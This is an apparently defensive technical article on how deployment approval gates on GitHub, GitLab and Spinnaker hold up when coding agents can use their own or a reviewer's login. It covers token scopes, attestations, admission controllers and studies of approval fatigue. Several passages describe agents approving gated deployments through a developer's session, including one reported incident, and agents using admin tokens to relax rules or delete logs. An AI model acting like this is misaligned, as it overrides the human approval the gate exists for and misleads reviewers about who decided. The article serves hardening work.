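GitHub releases the production environment's secrets when a reviewer approves the deployment, so it has to check that the approval came from that reviewer and that they aren't approving their own run. It checks both by account. If a coding agent uses its own account or another person's, the record can show two accounts taking part in a deployment that only one person knew about.

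### What a self-review rule compares

GitHub designed its option to prevent self-review to exclude "the same user who triggered the run". Let *I* be the account recorded as the initiator, *A* the account that approves and *R* the set of required reviewers, including every member of a listed team. With the option on, GitHub accepts an approval if

*A* ∈ *R* and *A* ≠ *I*.

The option requires different accounts to start and approve the run, but a team that selects it usually wants different people to make those decisions. The two conditions are equivalent if each person acts only through their own account and nothing else uses it. An agent can break this equivalence because Ruth can act through the agent's account and the agent can act through hers.

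It isn't always clear which account counts as having started a run. GitHub's API reference for workflow runs shows two accounts in a run's record, `actor` and `triggering_actor`. If a push started the run, the actor is the user who created the push. The two accounts can differ when one account re-runs a run that another started. GitHub tells reviewers only that they can't approve a deployment from a run they "initiated", so it's unclear which account this rule applies to after a re-run.

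Suppose Ruth's merge starts a release, the build fails because of a network error, and the agent re-runs it from its own account. If GitHub then treats the agent as the initiator, Ruth can approve a deployment that her own merge started. A team that lets agents re-run releases should test this in a harmless environment.

### Four cases

The table applies if Ruth and Owen are the only required reviewers, the option to prevent self-review is on, and the agent has no login other than the one mentioned. The shop has added two triggers to its release workflow, one that lets an account start it by hand and one that starts it overnight on a schedule.

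| Case | Recorded initiator | Who may approve | Does a second person take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks the agent for a release, and it starts the run from its own account | The agent's account | Ruth or Owen | Only if Owen approves |
| The agent starts the run with Ruth's login | Ruth | Owen | Yes, though Ruth may not know about the run |
| Ruth merges the agent's pull request, and the merge starts the run | Ruth | Owen | Yes |
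| A nightly schedule starts the run | The account GitHub associates with the schedule | Any reviewer with a different account | Only if the approver didn't also merge the changes |

Giving the agent its own account makes the log more accurate but weakens the self-review rule. The rule then bars only the agent from approving the run, and the agent was never a reviewer. Ruth can ask the agent for a release and approve it herself, because GitHub records two different accounts. If the agent had used her login, she would have had to wait for Owen to approve it.

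An agent using Ruth's login can't approve a run that it started. Owen should still ask Ruth about the run before he approves it, because her name in the record doesn't prove that she knows about it. Runs that Owen starts are a bigger problem, because GitHub then needs Ruth's approval, and any program with her login can give it.

The rule fits best when a person merges the change. Even then, Owen has probably already reviewed the pull request, since Ruth asked for the work. If he also approves the deployment, the second approval comes from someone who has already decided the change is good.

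Although nobody starts a scheduled run by hand, GitHub records an account for it, usually that of whoever last edited the schedule. If Ruth set up the schedule in the spring and Owen merged every change in tonight's release, Ruth can't approve the release but Owen can, so the rule excludes the wrong person. The shop could avoid this by scheduling only its staging deployments, or by adding a third reviewer who doesn't merge code. Before it schedules production releases, it should check whose account appears in the record of a past scheduled run.

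### A program can give the approval

A reviewer normally approves a deployment by clicking a button on the run's page. A program can do the same by sending a request to GitHub's API with a token, a string that proves which account is making the request. The token's owner must be a required reviewer, and the token must have enough permission.

The permission required depends on the kind of token. A classic personal access token or an OAuth app token (issued to a program authorized to act for a user) needs the broad `repo` scope. A fine-grained token, whose permissions its owner selects one by one, needs write access to deployments. An April 2025 copy of GitHub's *REST API endpoints for workflow runs* listed only read permissions for the same request, so teams that checked their tokens against that list should check them again for write access.

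The older page also included tokens that represent an app's installation rather than a user. An administrator can list only users and teams as required reviewers, so it isn't clear what such a token could approve. GitHub treats a machine account as a user, however. If somebody adds the agent's account to a team to let it read a repository, and that team is a required reviewer for production, the agent becomes an approver.

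Many developers already have a suitable token on their laptops, because GitHub's command-line tool stores one when they log in. UiPath, an automation software company, notes in its setup instructions that the tool inherits administrator permission on a repository from the user's login. Coding agents routinely use the same session. A reply in *Deployment and account setup should be automatable by the agent*, a forum thread about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, explains that the agent works with the session the developer has already granted and doesn't create or store long-lived credentials itself.

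In May 2026 an open-source maintainer reported that a coding agent had approved a gated job with his command-line login.

An agent could approve a deployment from a person's account without hostile intent. Suppose Owen merges a fix, the release waits for Ruth's approval, and Ruth asks the agent on her laptop to find out why the fix isn't live. GitHub's API returns the waiting environment, its reviewers and a field called `current_user_can_approve`, which is true for Ruth's account. If the agent thinks its task is to get the fix released, it might then approve the deployment. The record would show a merge by Owen and an approval by Ruth, just as it would if Ruth had reviewed and approved the release herself.

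The comment attached to an approval doesn't help an investigator much. GitHub requires one in the API but not on the web page. The API's sample comment, "Ship it!", gives no reason for the approval, and an agent can easily write a more convincing one.

Cursor's settings offer some protection on the laptop. According to the forum reply, developers can control which commands the agent runs without asking, and the defaults include an automatic review and a list of permitted terminal commands. But a developer might permit GitHub's command-line tool so that the agent can read issues, without considering that the same tool can approve deployments. If the agent asks first, the developer's permission to run the command may be the only human decision behind the approval that GitHub records.

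An administrator's token is more dangerous than a reviewer's, because an agent could use it to allow self-review or to add its own account to the reviewers.

### Copilot's rules stop at the merge

GitHub has thought carefully about identity for its own agent, Copilot cloud agent, but mainly for the earlier decisions:

| GitHub's rule | What it governs |
|---|---|
| Workflows don't run on Copilot's pull request until a user with write access approves them, unless an administrator waives this | Run approval |
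| Copilot can't mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it | Merge review |
| The user who asked for a pull request can't approve it | Merge review |
| The creator of an automation can't approve the pull requests it opens | Merge review |
| Copilot is the author of its commits and the requester is the co-author | The record only |

The attribution in the last row is useful to reviewers and investigators. GitHub also links to the agent's session log in each commit message, so Owen can see what Ruth asked for and what Copilot did before he reviews the result. But no deployment rule depends on the co-author's name. Once the pull request is merged into main, GitHub compares whoever approves the deployment with whoever started the run, and the person who requested the change may be neither.

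As a result, who can approve the deployment depends on who merges the change. Suppose Ruth asks Copilot for the checkout fix and Owen reviews it. If Ruth merges it, GitHub treats her as the initiator, and Owen has to approve the deployment as well as the code. If Owen merges it, he is the initiator and Ruth has to approve the deployment, even though GitHub wouldn't accept her approval of the same change during code review.

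The second arrangement is probably better for a team of two, even though it looks like a loophole. Owen has already read the code as an independent reviewer, and Ruth, who may not have read it when she typed the request, now has a reason to. In the first arrangement, Owen may be the only person who ever looks at it. The second depends on Ruth giving the approval herself, so she should not leave her login where an agent can use it. With a third reviewer, the shop could have Owen review and merge the change and the new person approve the deployment.

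Automations make the record harder to interpret. If Ruth set up an automation in January to update the shop's libraries every Monday, GitHub will still not accept her approval of its pull requests in October. This rule ensures that someone else looks at them, but Ruth may have forgotten the automation and be unable to explain what it changed.

### Self-approval on GitLab and Spinnaker

GitLab's check has the same weakness as GitHub's. If an agent triggers the pipeline from its own account, Ruth may approve the deployment she asked for. Before relying on the check with a GitLab service account or with Duo, GitLab's AI assistant, a team should run a test pipeline to see which account GitLab records as having triggered it. The team should also make sure that account isn't in an approver group.

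One borrowed login does less harm on GitLab if the team requires several approvals. An agent with Ines's login could give one of the shop's three approvals and start the job once it was approved, but two other people would still have to approve it first. GitHub requires only one approval, so one reviewer's login is enough. This is a good reason to require more than one approval for the riskiest deployments, even if a team trusts all its reviewers.

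In Spinnaker, an agent with Owen's login could start the pipeline and complete the manual judgment. Because it started the run as Owen, it would also have his production permissions, whether or not the team uses authentication propagation.

### Separate the accounts and remove the reviewer's login

The most useful remedy is to keep reviewers' logins away from agents. Teams often begin by creating a separate account for the agent instead, and if they do nothing else, they can make matters worse. The table shows what an agent could do in the shop, where only Ruth and Owen are reviewers and self-review isn't allowed:

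| Logins the agent can use | If the agent starts the run | If Owen starts the run |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Ruth or Owen must approve | Ruth must approve |
| Ruth's | Owen must approve | The agent can approve as Ruth |
| Its own and Ruth's | The agent can approve as Ruth | The agent can approve as Ruth |

In the third combination, the shop gives the agent its own account but still runs it on Ruth's laptop, where she is logged in. The agent could then start a release from one account and approve it from the other, which it couldn't do with Ruth's login alone. The shop should remove the agent's access to Ruth's login at the same time as it creates the new account.

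The agent needs to run where it can't read Ruth's files, such as on a separate machine or in a container. Copilot cloud agent works this way, and it can't run `git push` directly. That protection is lost if somebody stores a reviewer's token among the secrets GitHub gives the agent.

A separate machine is less convenient, and some developers will copy their logins to it when a command fails. Another option is to choose reviewers who don't use coding agents. A support manager, for example, probably has no command-line login for an agent to find. But she may be less able to judge a database migration, so this works best when an engineer has already reviewed the code.

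Under either arrangement, Ruth can still ask for a release and then approve it herself. The shop has to deal with that by controlling who starts the run.

### Give the agent a narrow token

If the agent must act in Ruth's name, she can give it a fine-grained token that lacks the permissions it doesn't need. Three of them affect deployments directly:

| Permission with write access | What the token can do |
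|---|---|
| Deployments | Approve or reject a waiting deployment, if the token's owner is a required reviewer |
| Actions | Re-run or cancel a run, and delete its logs |
| Administration | Change the environment's rules |

An agent that writes code and opens pull requests doesn't need any of these permissions. Teams might give an agent write access to Actions so it can re-run a test that fails at random, but the same permission lets it delete the log an investigator would need later. It would be safer to let the agent read the results and ask a person to re-run the test.

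GitHub's *managing your personal access tokens* describes classic tokens as less secure but lists tasks that fine-grained tokens can't yet do. These include using GitHub's package registry, working in several organizations at once, and writing to a public repository whose owner the user has no connection with. GitHub says it will close these gaps over time. Until then, an agent that publishes packages or contributes to other people's projects may need a classic token, and if that token has the `repo` scope, it can also approve its owner's deployments. The shop could give such a token to a machine account that isn't a reviewer anywhere.

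If an agent uses a token with narrow permissions issued to Ruth, the runs it starts are still in her name. The narrow permissions also do very little to limit the agent if her command-line session is still logged in on the same machine, since the agent can use whichever credential works.

### Ask the approver to log in again

A stored token proves only that somebody logged in at some point. A check at the moment of approval would be better evidence that a person is present. For example, GitHub requires a web session to approve a suspicious run, and npm uses two-factor authentication for staged packages.

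A team can't choose to apply the web-session rule to its own deployments. GitHub decides which runs to hold, and TechRepublic reports that GitHub hasn't disclosed how it identifies them or how often it expects to be wrong.

A web session is also weaker than a fresh login. Ruth's browser may stay logged in long after she typed her password, and some agents can operate a browser. A security key that she has to touch would be much harder for an agent to use without her knowledge.

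The shop could add this step with a custom deployment protection rule. Its own GitHub App would prompt the approver to touch a security key and would approve the deployment only after that. Because GitHub requires approval from both the reviewer and the custom rule, a reviewer's stolen token alone should no longer be enough to release the deployment. Another app couldn't approve in its place, because GitHub lets each app review only its own rules.

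This is a lot of work for a small team, which would have to run the app and protect its credentials. An agent that obtained those credentials could supply the confirmation itself. The prompt should also identify the deployment, or Ruth may touch the key while thinking about something else. GitHub's March 2026 plan mentions "richer approval and attestation gates" as a longer-term goal but gives no date.

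### Limit who can start the run

Workflow execution protections, GitHub's rules on who may start workflows, can prevent Ruth from both asking an agent for a release and approving it, though they don't affect who may approve a deployment.

GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes two kinds of rule. An actor rule lists who may start a workflow, which can include users, repository roles, GitHub Apps, Copilot and Dependabot (GitHub's tool for updating libraries). An event rule lists permitted triggers, such as a push or a manual start. GitHub suggests limiting manual starts to maintainers, so that write access to the code is no longer enough to start a release by hand.

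For the shop, that would mean giving Ruth and Owen the Maintain role and the agent only the Write role. The agent could still push to its branch and open pull requests, but a person would have to merge its work or start the release. GitHub would record that person as the initiator, so the self-review rule would again exclude someone who took part in the decision. If Ruth started the release, Owen would have to approve it.

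The shop shouldn't exclude the agent from every event, because if the agent's pushes can't start the tests, reviewers will have to judge its code without results. The shop could leave the rules in evaluation mode for a week or two and look for missing tests before enforcing them.

GitHub also lets a company set these rules for all its repositories at once, and they override a badly configured workflow file. An administrator of the shop's repository shouldn't be able to relax the company's rules, which helps if an agent obtains that administrator's login. But the rules don't stop a release that an agent starts with Ruth's login.

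### Protect the rules and watch for changes

The remedies so far depend on the environment's rules staying as the team set them. Turning off administrator bypass removes the quickest way around those rules, but an administrator can still edit the settings. So the shop should have as few administrators as possible, and none of them should do everyday work with an agent that can use their login.

It should also send an alert whenever the rules change, because a daily comparison with an agreed list would miss a rule that somebody relaxed at noon and restored at one. Changes worth an alert include a new reviewer, a new member of a reviewing team, and any change to the self-review or bypass options.

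An alert arrives after the change, and perhaps after the deployment too. If Ruth's account relaxed the rule, the alert should go to Owen as well, because an agent that can use her GitHub login may also be able to read her email. Owen can ask her whether she made the change, preferably in person or by phone.

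## What an approval covers: the run, the commit or the artifact

When a reviewer approves a deployment on GitHub or GitLab, they release one job in one run. GitHub describes required reviewers as people who "must approve workflow jobs". The run started from a particular commit, so the approval indirectly covers that commit. But the job deploys whatever its instructions fetch or build, and neither platform checks that those files came from the code people reviewed.

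With npm's staged publishing, by contrast, the maintainer approves a finished package, so users install the same files the maintainer approved. Around the end of November 2026, GitHub let maintainers use one two-factor confirmation to release staged versions of several packages. This saves time, but the maintainer has several packages to check before confirming.

### What can change after a review

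Suppose Owen reviews the checkout fix on Monday morning and approves its deployment at 3 p.m. Even if nobody edits the fix in between, the release can contain code he hasn't seen.

Some of the code in the image may come from libraries that the shop's build downloads from npm. If the shop specifies version `^2.4.0` of a currency library, npm may install any later version below 3.0.0, so two builds of the same commit can contain different code. A lockfile, which records exact versions and their hashes, prevents this if the build installs strictly from it. The image also starts from a base image, such as a standard Node.js one, and its publisher may regularly move the tag to a newer build.

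GitLab's *Dependency Firewall* (2026) warns that coding agents now add open-source packages on their own, often without any check. In June 2026, GitLab's researchers found five malicious Python packages, four with names imitating popular libraries. The company's firewall, in early access since October, can block such packages before they reach a build. GitHub announced a similar firewall for npm the same month. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026), companies can set their own waiting period for new versions, and a developer turns the firewall on by pointing npm at it. If a company keeps that npm setting in its repository, reviewers should watch for edits to it.

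Moving a version tag can also change the actions a workflow runs. This happened in the tj-actions attack, which exposed secrets in more than 23,000 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Chainguard locks down CI/CD with secure-by-default actions* (2026).

Image tags are just as movable. If the deploy job specifies `shop:october`, the servers download whichever image has that tag at the time. Another build, or anyone with the registry token, could move the tag after Owen approves. Nobody can move a digest to a different image, because it is a hash of the image's contents.

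A release also includes everything else people have merged since the last deployment. If the live version is commit *L* and the new one is commit *N*, the release contains every commit in *N*'s history that isn't in *L*'s. Suppose the shop merges a new address form, a library update and the checkout fix on Monday, and Owen is too busy to look at the first two deployments. When he approves the run called "Fix checkout rounding", he ships all three changes.

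Rejecting a deployment doesn't remove its commit from main. If Owen rejects the address form because it loses postcodes, the faulty form will still go out with the checkout fix an hour later unless somebody reverts the commit.

### One release, built in two ways

Suppose the shop's deploy job rebuilds the image from source. The build job finishes at noon, and the team tests that image on staging. At 2 p.m. the currency library's publisher releases version 2.5.0, which rounds half-pennies differently. Owen approves at 3 p.m. The deploy job checks out the right commit, but `docker build` installs version 2.5.0, so customers get an image that nobody has tested.

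Teams may rebuild to avoid running a registry or because their build inserts production settings. But rebuilding runs the build's tools and any installation scripts on the machine that holds the production credentials.

The alternative is to build the image once, record its digest and deploy only that digest. In the shop's workflow, the two jobs would look like this:

```yaml
  build:
    needs: test
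    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: registry
    permissions:
      contents: read
      id-token: write
      attestations: write
    outputs:
      digest: ${{ steps.image.outputs.digest }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      # The registry login goes here.
      - id: image
        uses: docker/build-push-action@v6
        with:
          push: true
          tags: registry.example/shop:${{ github.sha }}
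      - uses: actions/attest-build-provenance@v3
        with:
          subject-name: registry.example/shop
          subject-digest: ${{ steps.image.outputs.digest }}

  deploy:
    needs: build
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production
    permissions:
      contents: read
      id-token: write
      attestations: read
    env:
      IMAGE: registry.example/shop@${{ needs.build.outputs.digest }}
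    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      # The registry login goes here too.
      - name: Check where the image came from
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        run: >
          gh attestation verify "oci://$IMAGE"
          --repo shop-org/shop
          --source-ref refs/heads/main
      - name: Migrate the database and deploy
        env:
          DB_PASSWORD: ${{ secrets.DB_PASSWORD }}
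        run: ./deploy.sh "$IMAGE"
```

The build job uploads the image, passes its digest to the deploy job and creates an attestation, a signed record of how, where and from which commit it built the image. The digest already exists when Owen approves. The deploy job checks the attestation and gives `deploy.sh` the image's full address, which ends in the digest. The 2 p.m. library release doesn't affect the deployment, because the noon image contains the old version. A GitLab pipeline can pass a digest between jobs in much the same way.

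| What can change | Deploy job rebuilds | Deploy job accepts one digest |
|---|---|---|
| A library or base image, between the build and the deployment | Can reach customers | Removed |
| The image's tag, after approval | Can reach customers | Removed |
| A library, between code review and the build | Can reach customers | Can reach customers, though tests on the image may catch it |
| An action's version tag | Can alter the build or the deployment | Can alter the build or the deployment |
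| Other commits on main | Included | Included |

The third row shows a weakness in the order of the shop's jobs. The test job installs the libraries before the build job installs its own copy, so the tests may pass with different versions from those in the image. The shop should build the image first and then run the tests on it.

Deploying by digest still leaves `deploy.sh` outside the image. The script comes from the repository and can change the database as well as the servers, so an approver has to consider it separately.

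### How an attestation works

GitHub's *Artifact Attestations is generally available* (2024) introduces artifact attestations for images, packages and other files, with a command to check them. The build job first proves its identity with an OIDC token. Sigstore, a public project for signing software, provides the signing method, so the shop doesn't have to keep its own signing key. GitHub explains that the signed record ties the artifact's digest to the workflow, repository, commit and event that produced it. The record can also cover a software bill of materials, which lists the open-source libraries in the image.

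To check an image, a program computes its digest, finds the attestation for that digest and verifies the signature. It then compares the signed details with what the team expects. Without that comparison, the signature proves only that some workflow built the image.

SLSA, whose rules on source code require two people at the highest level, has separate levels for builds. The requirements below follow the summary in *Verified Builds*, a guide to signing software:

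| Build level | Requirement | What it would mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An image with no record of its origin |
| 1 | A record of the build exists | The build job could write the record itself, unsigned |
| 2 | A hosted build platform signs the record | GitHub's artifact attestations alone |
| 3 | The platform isolates the build and prevents forged records | Attestations plus a reusable build workflow |

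The guide says that moving from level 1 to level 2 takes almost no extra work on hosted runners. Level 3 takes more engineering because the code that builds the image mustn't be able to forge the record. Agent Zone's *Pipeline Security Hardening with SLSA*, for example, has a reusable workflow sign the record on a separate machine, and the build job never has the signing keys. GitHub's *Using artifact attestations* also recommends reusable workflows for level 3. If the shop kept that workflow in a repository its agents can't change, an agent could still edit the program but not the instructions for building it.

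### Refusing images at the servers

The shop's deploy job checks the attestation, but an agent can edit that job and remove the check. Someone with a stolen registry token and access to the servers could deploy without the job. For this reason, Nirmata (2026) argues that attestations alone give a team "visibility, but not assurance", and that something has to evaluate them at deployment.

If the shop runs its images on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of servers called a cluster, it can use an admission controller. This program checks requests before the cluster carries them out:

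1. The deploy job asks the cluster to run the shop's image with a particular digest.
2. The cluster sends the request to the admission controller before starting anything.
3. The controller finds the attestation for that digest and verifies its signature.
4. It checks that the repository, workflow and branch match the shop's policy.
5. The cluster starts the image if everything matches and refuses it otherwise.

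Kyverno, an open-source policy controller that Nirmata supports, can do this. So can OPA Gatekeeper, which is also open source. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) introduced a plugin for it. Google Cloud has a comparable check called Binary Authorization. Because the cluster enforces the rule, it applies equally to a GitHub job, a Spinnaker stage and a command from Ruth's laptop. An agent with administrator access to the cluster could still change the rule.

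The shop's policy should require an attestation to come from both the main branch and its release workflow. If the policy accepts any attestation from the shop's repository, it will accept an image that an edited workflow built on an agent's branch, just as a broad cloud condition accepts a test job.

Even a strict policy doesn't check for Owen's approval. An image from main has a valid attestation as soon as the build finishes, even if Owen later rejects its deployment. Last year's image, which may have a known security flaw, also has a valid attestation.

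The shop could connect the approval to the image by having the deploy job sign a second record for the digest, since that job can't start until Owen approves. GitHub's plugin accepts custom attestations, so the cluster could require this record alongside the build record. The policy would have to verify that the record came from a job in the production environment. GitHub lists the environment among the details it records, but the shop should inspect a real attestation before relying on it. As with OIDC, the shop would also need to keep production's reviewer rule in place.

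### A faithful build of a bad change

Suppose the agent's checkout fix rounds every price down to the nearest pound. The build job builds exactly that code, GitHub signs an accurate record of the build, and the cluster admits the image. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, a free-software conference, summarise this limit as "Signed != secure", since the signature doesn't show that the code is correct.

The attestation would still name the right commit and workflow if the build downloaded a malicious library, or if a compromised action altered the files on the runner just before the build, even though the image contained something else. *Verified Builds* similarly points out that compromised builds have valid signatures, and notes that provenance helps only if someone checks it. After an attack, the shop can use the record to find every image that a particular workflow produced, which makes the cleanup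 faster.

### Locking the actions

Even when a workflow deploys by digest, a maintainer can move the version tag of an action it uses. Pinning each action to a full commit hash keeps a moved tag from affecting the workflow, and since August 2025 administrators have been able to require pinning in every workflow (GitHub, 2025). Another option is an immutable release, whose tag the maintainer can't move. GitHub made these generally available in October 2025, but Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* (2026) points out that each action's publisher has to choose to use them.

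Both methods can miss nested actions. If an action calls another by a movable tag, pinning the outer action doesn't pin the inner one. GitHub's March 2026 plan addressed this with a `dependencies:` section in the workflow file, listing direct and nested actions with their hashes. If a hash didn't match, GitHub would stop the run before any job began. In Classmethod's sample of the planned format, the workflow names two actions, but the list has three entries because the attestation action calls another one.

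GitHub made these workflow lockfiles generally available on its Enterprise Cloud, Team and Free plans by early November 2026, about a month later than it had planned in March. The released format may differ from the sample, so the shop should follow GitHub's current instructions.

A workflow lockfile pins actions, but not npm libraries, which need their own lockfile, or the base image, which needs a digest. Pinned actions also miss security fixes until someone updates them, as Packagist's *Securing our GitHub Actions workflows with zizmor* notes. An agent can update them, but a reviewer can't tell a good hash from a bad one by eye. The reviewer should check that the hash belongs to an official release in the action's own repository.

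### Whether the record shows an agent

An attestation identifies the commit, but the details GitHub lists don't include the commit's author. Owen has to look that up in the repository. If Copilot cloud agent wrote the commit, he will find the agent's signature, Ruth's name as co-author and a link to the session log.

These details may not reach main. Squash merging on GitHub combines the pull request's commits into one new commit, which Copilot's signature doesn't cover, and the link is kept only if it is in the new commit's message. An ordinary merge keeps the original commits. A team that squashes should check that its merged commits still contain the co-author line and the link, or at least the pull request's number.

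Co-author lines don't always name the person who requested the work. One merged GitHub pull request that pins actions to commit hashes lists Copilot as the co-author. A program that checks only the author field could miss agent work credited this way. If an agent on Ruth's laptop commits under her name without adding a co-author line, neither the commit nor the attestation will show that an agent was involved.

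GitHub makes the session logs available to administrators, so a team whose reviewers aren't administrators should check that they can open the links.

In October 2026, GitHub's setting for deleting old logs and build files began to delete run records too. The shop should therefore save each deployment's digest, commit range and approver somewhere that keeps them longer.

### What the approver should see

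Owen shouldn't have to collect this information from several pages before he clicks a button. A job without production credentials can gather it after the build and write it to the run's summary page. For Monday's release, the summary might look like this:

| Item | Monday's release |
|---|---|
| Commits since the live version | Three: address form, library update, checkout fix |
| Authors and requesters | Ruth wrote the address form. Copilot wrote the checkout fix at Ruth's request and the library update through her automation |
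| Image | Digest beginning `sha256:9f2c`, built from main, attestation valid |
| Changes to pipeline files | One line in `deploy.sh` |
| Tests on this image | 212 passed, 3 skipped |
| Way to roll back | Previous digest. The database change only adds a column, so the old image still works |

The commit range has to start from the commit that is live, which may not be the previous merge. GitHub's deployment records can identify it, unless the job used `deployment: false`. The pipeline row should cover workflow files, the image's build instructions, deployment scripts and every lockfile, with links to the edits. The test row should count skipped tests separately because, on GitHub, a skipped check can satisfy a merge requirement.

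All of these entries should come from Git, the registry and the test results. An agent's description of its change can be useful background, but it describes what the agent meant to do and could omit a one-line edit to `deploy.sh`. An agent can also edit the job that writes the summary, so a custom deployment rule that posts the same facts from an app outside the repository would be more dependable.

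The rollback entry needs a person's judgment because redeploying the previous digest doesn't undo a database change. If the migration had deleted a column instead of adding one, the old image might fail as soon as it started, and the team would need a tested backup before Owen approved. The old image must also still be in the registry, so automatic cleanup rules should keep the live version and the one before it.

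## How often human approvers catch bad changes

No published study appears to measure how often deployment approvers catch bad changes written by coding agents. Researchers and companies have instead studied merge reviews, approval boards and the permission prompts that agents show their users. This is indirect evidence about deployment gates, and some of it comes from companies that sell coding agents or deployment tools.

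Approval rates are the easiest figures to find, but they don't reveal how many bad changes an approver catches. Let *p* be the share of changes that are bad, *c* the share of bad changes that the approver rejects, and *f* the share of good changes that the approver rejects by mistake. The approver then approves

1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

of all changes. Suppose four in every 100 of the shop's changes are bad. If Owen reads carefully and rejects three of the four and none of the good ones, he approves 97%. If he reads nothing and rejects 3% of changes at random, he also approves 97%, but he catches only 3% of the bad ones. Telling the two apart takes a test in which somebody already knows which changes are bad.

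### Permission prompts and a planted command

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, the questions its coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. For the test, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

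Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own at risk.

Deployment requests are probably easier to review well than permission prompts, because they arrive less often and usually concern a colleague's finished change, while a prompt interrupts the user's own work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The difference suggests that people look harder at a whole plan than at one small step, although 39% isn't a catch rate, because a user may reject a sound plan out of preference.

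Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the decline in attention as "approval fatigue". Some users respond by turning off the approval prompts, and in Anthropic's data a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. An administrator who routinely overrides a deployment gate is doing much the same thing.

### Approval boards before coding agents

The best-known evidence on approving releases is older than coding agents. DORA, a research program on software delivery, studied approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that judges proposed changes). Its 2018 book, *Accelerate*, found that organizations with external approval delivered changes more slowly, deployed less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. External approval had no correlation with the share of changes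 that failed. *Accelerate* concluded that such approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

That conclusion goes further than a correlation can support. Organizations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up approval boards, which could hide a real benefit of the boards. The finding also concerns approval by outsiders, and Owen is a teammate. The book recommended review by teammates, combined with automated checks. DORA's guidance still advises against heavyweight external approval, and Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, notes that streamlined approval is part of DORA's core model.

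A review by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is more relevant to deployment gates because it examined changes to live systems. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that the review covered more than one million changes that financial firms made in 2019, an average of 35,000 per firm. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes.

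Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. That figure alone proves little, because so few changes were bad that even an excellent board would have approved most changes. It is more telling that some firms' boards described in HSF Kramer (2021) had not rejected a single change, though their questions may have improved some proposals. Osborne Clarke adds that most firms told the regulator they were confident in their boards, but the wider findings didn't support that confidence.

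The review shows that a formal approval step can run for a year without a refusal. It doesn't show how well one engineer would judge an agent's work, because people wrote these changes and committees with many other duties judged them.

### How people review agents' code

In merge review, as in deployment approval, a person decides whether a change may proceed, and the same person often does both. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines 786 merged pull requests at a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. In the last two weeks of the study, all 263 non-bot merges into main had an approval from an account other than the change author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji kept no record of which approvals were personal decisions and which the agent made alone.

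Forty-three of those 71 changes had reached production by the end of the study, so counting approvals can overstate how often a person looked at a change. Reviewers asked for changes on 5.2% of pull requests after the team began enforcing review, up from 2.7% before. These rates measure how often reviewers objected, and nobody knows how many faults they missed.

The startup's two other engineers told Manji that review helped when they tested a change against something outside the edited lines. One of them ran a new test five times, and it failed three times, although the automated check had passed. That engineer also approved two other pull requests on the condition that a fix would follow. The platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. An approver on GitHub who has a condition should therefore reject the deployment or leave it waiting until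 the condition is met.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% received no review. Of those reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones.

Much of that gap reflects which repositories agents work in. In repositories where both agents and people had opened pull requests, about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's had at least one human reviewer, by the study's counts. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's. A reviewer who directs the agent is partly a co-author, and is less useful as an independent check at the deployment gate later.

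Reviewers seem to be wary of agents' work. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. Neither result shows whether this wariness led reviewers to find more faults.

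### When reviewers have twice as much to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were each opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled.

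| Pull requests that received | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. People who approve deployments would probably react the same way under that pressure, though the study didn't examine deployment approvals.

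Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. This could mean that the missing human reviews had rarely caught anything important, that AI reviewers caught the same faults, or that faults stayed in the code and nobody reverted it. He et al. see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects and incidents never lead to a revert. The company was also unusually favorable to AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

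*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. With autonomous agents, commits rose by a cumulative 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks but doesn't identify approval gates as one of them. A GitHub release is also not the same as a deployment to a company's servers.

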